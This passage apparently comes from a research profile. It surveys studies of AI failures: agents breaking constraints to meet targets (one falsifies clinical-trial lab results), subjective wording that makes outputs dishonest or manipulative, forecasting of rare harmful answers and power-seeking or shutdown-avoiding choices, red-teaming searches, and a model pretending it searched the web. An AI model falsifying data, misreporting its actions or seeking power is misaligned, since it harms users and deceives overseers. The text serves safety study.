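Jiang and Tang do not call this behaviour reward hacking, a term they reserve for cases in which the designer has specified the goal badly. They argue that agents can also break clear rules that they have understood. If a blocked payment leads to trouble because nobody told the agent which accounts it could use, a clearer instruction may help, but the developer needs some other safeguard when the agent already has that instruction and ignores it.

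Some AI agents break rules far more often than others, depending on the model. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios, each with a performance target that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety constraints. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 met the criteria. MiniMax-M2.7 detected the shortfall, then overwrote the lab results of 25 ineligible patients and described the originals as probable data entry errors.

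A panel of models judged whether each violation was intentional. Claude Opus 4.7 had no such violations, while Grok 4.20 had them in 62.8% of its runs, and nine of the 12 models had them in at least a quarter. Some agents broke rules even when the prompt mentioned the target without insisting on it. Newer models had a higher violation rate than their predecessors in four product families and a lower rate in five.

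These scenarios are designed to make violations tempting, and Li and colleagues caution that the rates do not estimate how often agents break rules in real use. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of deployed agents, also notes that there is little evidence about which failures emerge when agents operate continuously among real people. The later studies support the claim that feedback during a task can lead a model to behave in ways it would not at the start, but they provide much less evidence about how common this is outside experiments.

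### What models do when told to be witty

People often steer models with subjective words, asking for a "witty" essay or an "enthusiastic" article. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) looked for cases where such words change a model's writing in ways people do not expect. Their method, TED (thesaurus error detector), compares two tables of word pairs, one showing which words have similar effects on the model's output and the other showing which words people expect to have similar effects.

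To build the model's table, the researchers first ask for, say, an enthusiastic article about cats. They then remove "enthusiastic" from the request and calculate how the embedding of the prompt would have to change to make the same article more probable:

e(w) = ∇ log p(o_w | x)

Here x is the request without the word w, and o_w is the text the model wrote when the request included w. TED takes the gradient with respect to the embedding of the first token in the user's request. It uses gradients to describe a word's effect, whereas ARCA used them to choose tokens. Averaging the gradients over 100 requests gives a vector, or list of numbers, for each word. If the vectors for two words point in almost the same direction, TED records the words as having similar effects.

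For the other table, human annotators said whether they would expect a request for one quality to produce more of another. Three people labelled each pair, and the researchers kept only unanimous judgements. The annotators needed to label only 1,260 of the 27,084 possible pairs, because TED had already selected those the model treated as very similar or very different.

A disagreement between the tables predicts one of two errors. The model may add something unexpected, such as insults when the user asks for light-hearted text, or fail to add something expected, such as detail when the user asks for thoroughness. To check the predictions, the researchers generated text with and without the word in the prompt and asked GPT-4 which version showed more of the second quality.

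They tested the small open models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In some tests, the model had to write something new, and in others it had to edit its own answer to an ethical question.

| Model | Instruction | Unexpected result | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Write an enthusiastic piece | More dishonest | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | Write a humorous piece | More inaccurate | 100% |
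| Llama 3 8B | Edit an answer to be humorous | More demeaning | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | Write a witty piece | More disrespectful | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | Edit an answer to be witty | More harassing | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | Edit an answer to promote the "value of freedom" | More manipulative | 85% |

The 97% figure means that GPT-4 almost always judged the enthusiastic version to be the more dishonest of the two, not that 97% of the enthusiastic pieces contained lies. In one example, Llama's enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope announced that water vapour had been detected on Mars and called it a possible sign of life. Other examples are more debatable. The researchers list a playful article on wildlife photography as more "unpleasant" than the plain version because of jokes such as one about sneaking up on animals "like a ninja".

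The table shows some of the most striking cases. In a random sample of unexpected additions that TED predicted for Llama's new writing, the effect appeared in 79.7% of comparisons on average, compared with 48.1% for pairs chosen only because people did not expect them to go together. TED was less successful at predicting missing qualities for the same model and task, with averages of 28.0% and 12.2% respectively. GPT-4's judgements were reasonably reliable. In a check of 200 examples, it agreed with the human annotators 97% of the time when all three annotators agreed.

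These side effects could also affect training. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a model edits its answers to follow written principles and then learns from the edited answers. The phrase "value of freedom" came from the principles for Claude, although Jones and colleagues did not test Claude. If a model makes its answers more manipulative while editing them to promote freedom, training on those edits could reinforce the manipulation. Another model might not catch the mistake because it could misunderstand the words in the same way.

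The researchers therefore wanted people to stay involved in supervision, but suggested that people could compare concepts instead of grading every output. A developer who found that "enthusiastic" led to dishonesty could try "energetic", or train the model on examples that were both enthusiastic and honest. The researchers also called for tests that more closely match how people use models.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that testing models one at a time can understate the risk of misuse, because models that are safe individually may not be safe in combination. They recommended that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, go beyond testing models in isolation.

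## Anthropic: predicting rare failures, 2024 to 2026

Jones had moved to Anthropic by February 2025, when *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) listed it as his affiliation. He had already worked with Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, later his colleagues at Anthropic, on *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which dblp dates to 2024. A March 2026 summary of *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) still listed him at Anthropic.

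At Berkeley, Jones had mostly searched for inputs that make a model fail. In the forecasting paper, he and joint first author Meg Tong tried to predict how badly a model that passes its tests will behave once people send it far more queries than the tests included.

### Why small tests miss rare failures

A test may contain 1,000 queries, while people send a popular model billions a day. Suppose one query in 50,000 gets a model to give dangerous instructions. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including at least one such query, but 100,000 queries from the same source have an 86% chance.

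Chance also affects the answers, because models usually choose their tokens partly at random. The same query can get hundreds of refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it chose tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

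Jones and colleagues therefore measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. Even when no single query looks dangerous, a failure can be likely across many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%.

Elicitation probabilities are also informative when a model passes a test, because they distinguish a query that would produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts from one that would do so once in a billion, even if the model refuses both.

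### Extending a straight line

To make a forecast, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score is an estimate of the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is an estimate of the level that one in 100 reaches. If ψ(n) is the level that one query in n reaches, the method assumes that for large n

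log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

where a and b are constants. The researchers find them by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores. They then extend the line to the number of queries they expect in deployment and convert the score back into a probability.

In this invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. A line through these two points gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

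| Number of queries | Highest score ψ | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.41 to the score, which multiplies −log p by two thirds. The line on the ψ scale never takes p past 100%, and p grows more slowly than if it kept rising tenfold, to 10% and then 100%. In this example, the line also predicts that about one query in 47 million would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

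The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in random samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line.

Jones and colleagues argued by analogy, without a proof, that their scores behave this way. In training, a model's prediction error falls along a predictable curve as computation increases. They reasoned that taking the worst of more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar curve. The main support for the method is therefore how well its forecasts match the results.

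### Forecasting dangerous answers

In the first tests, the researchers tried to forecast whether models would reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each one. The researchers then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

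For most tests, they chose one sentence of harmful information per substance and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. This calculation takes only one run of the model per query, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words.

They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

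| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability (from 1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row uses the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence, because the probabilities of whole sentences were usually too low to cross the thresholds. The bell curve does especially badly here, since a moderate underestimate of the highest scores makes dangerous queries seem thousands of times rarer than they are.

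An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, but 72% of the straight-line forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The average error was below two percentage points, so these misses mostly concern very small probabilities. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives the share within a factor of ten as 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

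The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a model too confidently. The straight line underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the straight line tends to overestimate, which is the safer error.

In another, smaller test, the researchers drew at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by about 17 percentage points on average. In three quarters of cases, they were right about whether it would exceed 50%. This test is a better guide to practical use than the tests with fixed sentences, but drawing so many answers takes a lot of computation.

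### Forecasting misaligned actions

The method applies even when users have no bad intentions. Developers use system messages to adapt a model to different jobs, and a few of these messages might accidentally make it behave badly. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 such messages for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave the model two-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown, and copying itself or important information elsewhere. In Anthropic's example of a power-seeking choice, the model chooses creating new policies over analysing existing ones.

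Over all the questions, the forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points, on the questions where no test message had made the misaligned choice more likely than the other one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. When the researchers averaged results over several questions, the two methods did about equally well. They also warned that a model's answers to such questions might not match what it does in open-ended work.

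Forecasts can also help red-teamers decide how to spend a fixed budget, for example on a few queries from an expensive model or many from a cheap one. In 223 such comparisons between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

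### When the forecasts fail

All these tests drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. In practice, attackers change their approach when a model refuses, and people find new uses for more capable models. The simulated deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets, because checking forecasts for billions of queries would cost too much. Jones and colleagues expected the trend to hold at larger scales but did not show this.

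In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

Their explanation is that a small test can miss a kind of query. Suppose that ordinary insults make up nearly all of a test, while one prompt in 10,000 uses a rare phrasing that the model handles much worse. The ten highest scores come only from the ordinary insults, so the line fitted to them doesn't account for the rare phrasing. This can happen even when test and deployment queries come from the same source. Scores can also deviate from a straight line without any separate group of queries.

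Schwarzer and Niekum also showed that random variation in the top ten scores usually raises the forecast, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. This tendency offers little protection if the test is missing a dangerous kind of query.

They proposed training the model so that forecasts about it become more accurate. They repeatedly split the queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and penalised the difference between the forecast and the actual highest scores. The training adjusts a score only to lower it, which discourages the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version for the toxic prompts cut it by a median factor of 3.3.

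Another approach is to test a new model on conversations people had with an earlier one. Jones and colleagues had suggested building tests from past use, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had the new model write the next answer in these conversations and counted how often it misbehaved. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour correlated strongly with the rates after release (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

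Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real systems rather than changes in what users asked. Using real conversations also does not solve the problem of scale. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

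Angell and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities with fewer answers by using importance sampling, which Jones and colleagues had suggested. In this method, researchers draw answers from a distribution that produces more failures and then correct for this. Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could measure a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also used the results to forecast harm on new queries, without relying on a fixed sentence or key word. However, they found that small, harmless changes in wording could shift a query's probability by several powers of ten, so researchers can infer little about similar queries from a precise figure for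 one.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise presents its direct estimates as possible inputs to Jones's forecasts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often 12 models produce extremely long answers. It uses artificial prompts, so its figures allow comparisons between models but do not predict rates in real use.

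### Searching for types of query

A developer could also look for rare failures by optimising prompts to cause them, as Jones had done with ARCA in 2023. In the forecasting paper, he and his colleagues argued that this can mislead. The search may find a failure that depends on such an unusual prompt that no user will ever trigger it, or miss a likely failure because it looks at the wrong kind of input or stops before finding the best prompt. They suggested that developers weigh the two methods against each other, since forecasting relies on assumptions of its own.

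Abstractive red-teaming is meant to keep the power of optimisation while avoiding prompts that nobody would write. Nate Rahn and Allison Qi led the work as joint first authors through the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Jones was last author, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. Rahn and colleagues search for categories of ordinary queries, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, that often make a model violate its character specification, a written statement of how it should behave. If many different queries in a category cause the same failure, the failure does not depend on exact wording, and a real user is more likely to run into it.

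In the search, one model proposes categories and a second writes queries that fit a given category. The researchers trained both on 1.4 million public user queries, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had described each query's topic, tone and format. The target model answers the queries, and a reward model scores how badly each answer violates a chosen principle. A category's score is the average over 16 queries.

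Rahn and colleagues introduced two search algorithms. Category-level reinforcement learning trains the first model to propose categories that lead to worse answers, but leaves the query writer unchanged so the queries remain varied and natural. Query-category iteration needs no training during the search. It keeps the five queries with the worst answers so far and prompts Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify their common features. It then tests queries that share only some of these features, along with queries from random categories, and updates the five. For example, if the five queries are all about prisons and call for lists and short descriptions, testing these features in different combinations can show which ones matter.

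The character specification consisted of 12 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, including rules against being sexist, supporting illegal activity or claiming to have a human life history. In the main comparison, the researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4.1-Mini on three principles, with 102,400 queries per search. In all 12 combinations of model and principle, both algorithms found categories with much higher violation scores than random sampling did. Reinforcement learning found the highest-scoring category in seven combinations. Query-category iteration did so in the other five and needed fewer queries to find high-scoring categories.

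These scores have two weaknesses. The algorithms were optimising the same reward model the researchers used to compare them, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, as happened with the toxicity classifier in Jones's 2023 work. The comparison also allowed queries that openly asked for bad behaviour. To find more surprising failures, the researchers ran searches with a filter that gave such queries the lowest score. These searches included three Claude models.

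In one of these searches, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote essays about the Spring Festival in which it fondly remembered a childhood in China. This clearly breaks the rule against claiming a human past, and a student might easily ask for such an essay. Other cases are more debatable. Llama often predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a timeline of technology over hundreds or thousands of years. The principle forbids threatening humanity or advocating AI supremacy, but a gloomy prediction does not necessarily do either.

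A category's score measures how badly the model answers such queries, but not how many people will send them. A category with five or six conditions may be very rare, so a developer would need data on real use to decide which problems to fix first. Rahn and colleagues suggest using the categories to revise the character specification or to write new training examples, but have not tested whether either prevents the failures.

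### Other papers from the Anthropic years

dblp lists Jones as a co-author of three further papers from 2025 on related subjects. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* is about attackers who plant harmful examples in training data, and *Beyond Data Filtering* is about removing unwanted capabilities from models. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* is closer to the forecasting work, since it concerns the power laws that appear when models make repeated attempts at a task. Jones was also last author of a paper by Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, which extends his Berkeley work on combined models by showing that safeguards on one model's outputs cannot by themselves prevent misuse involving other models.
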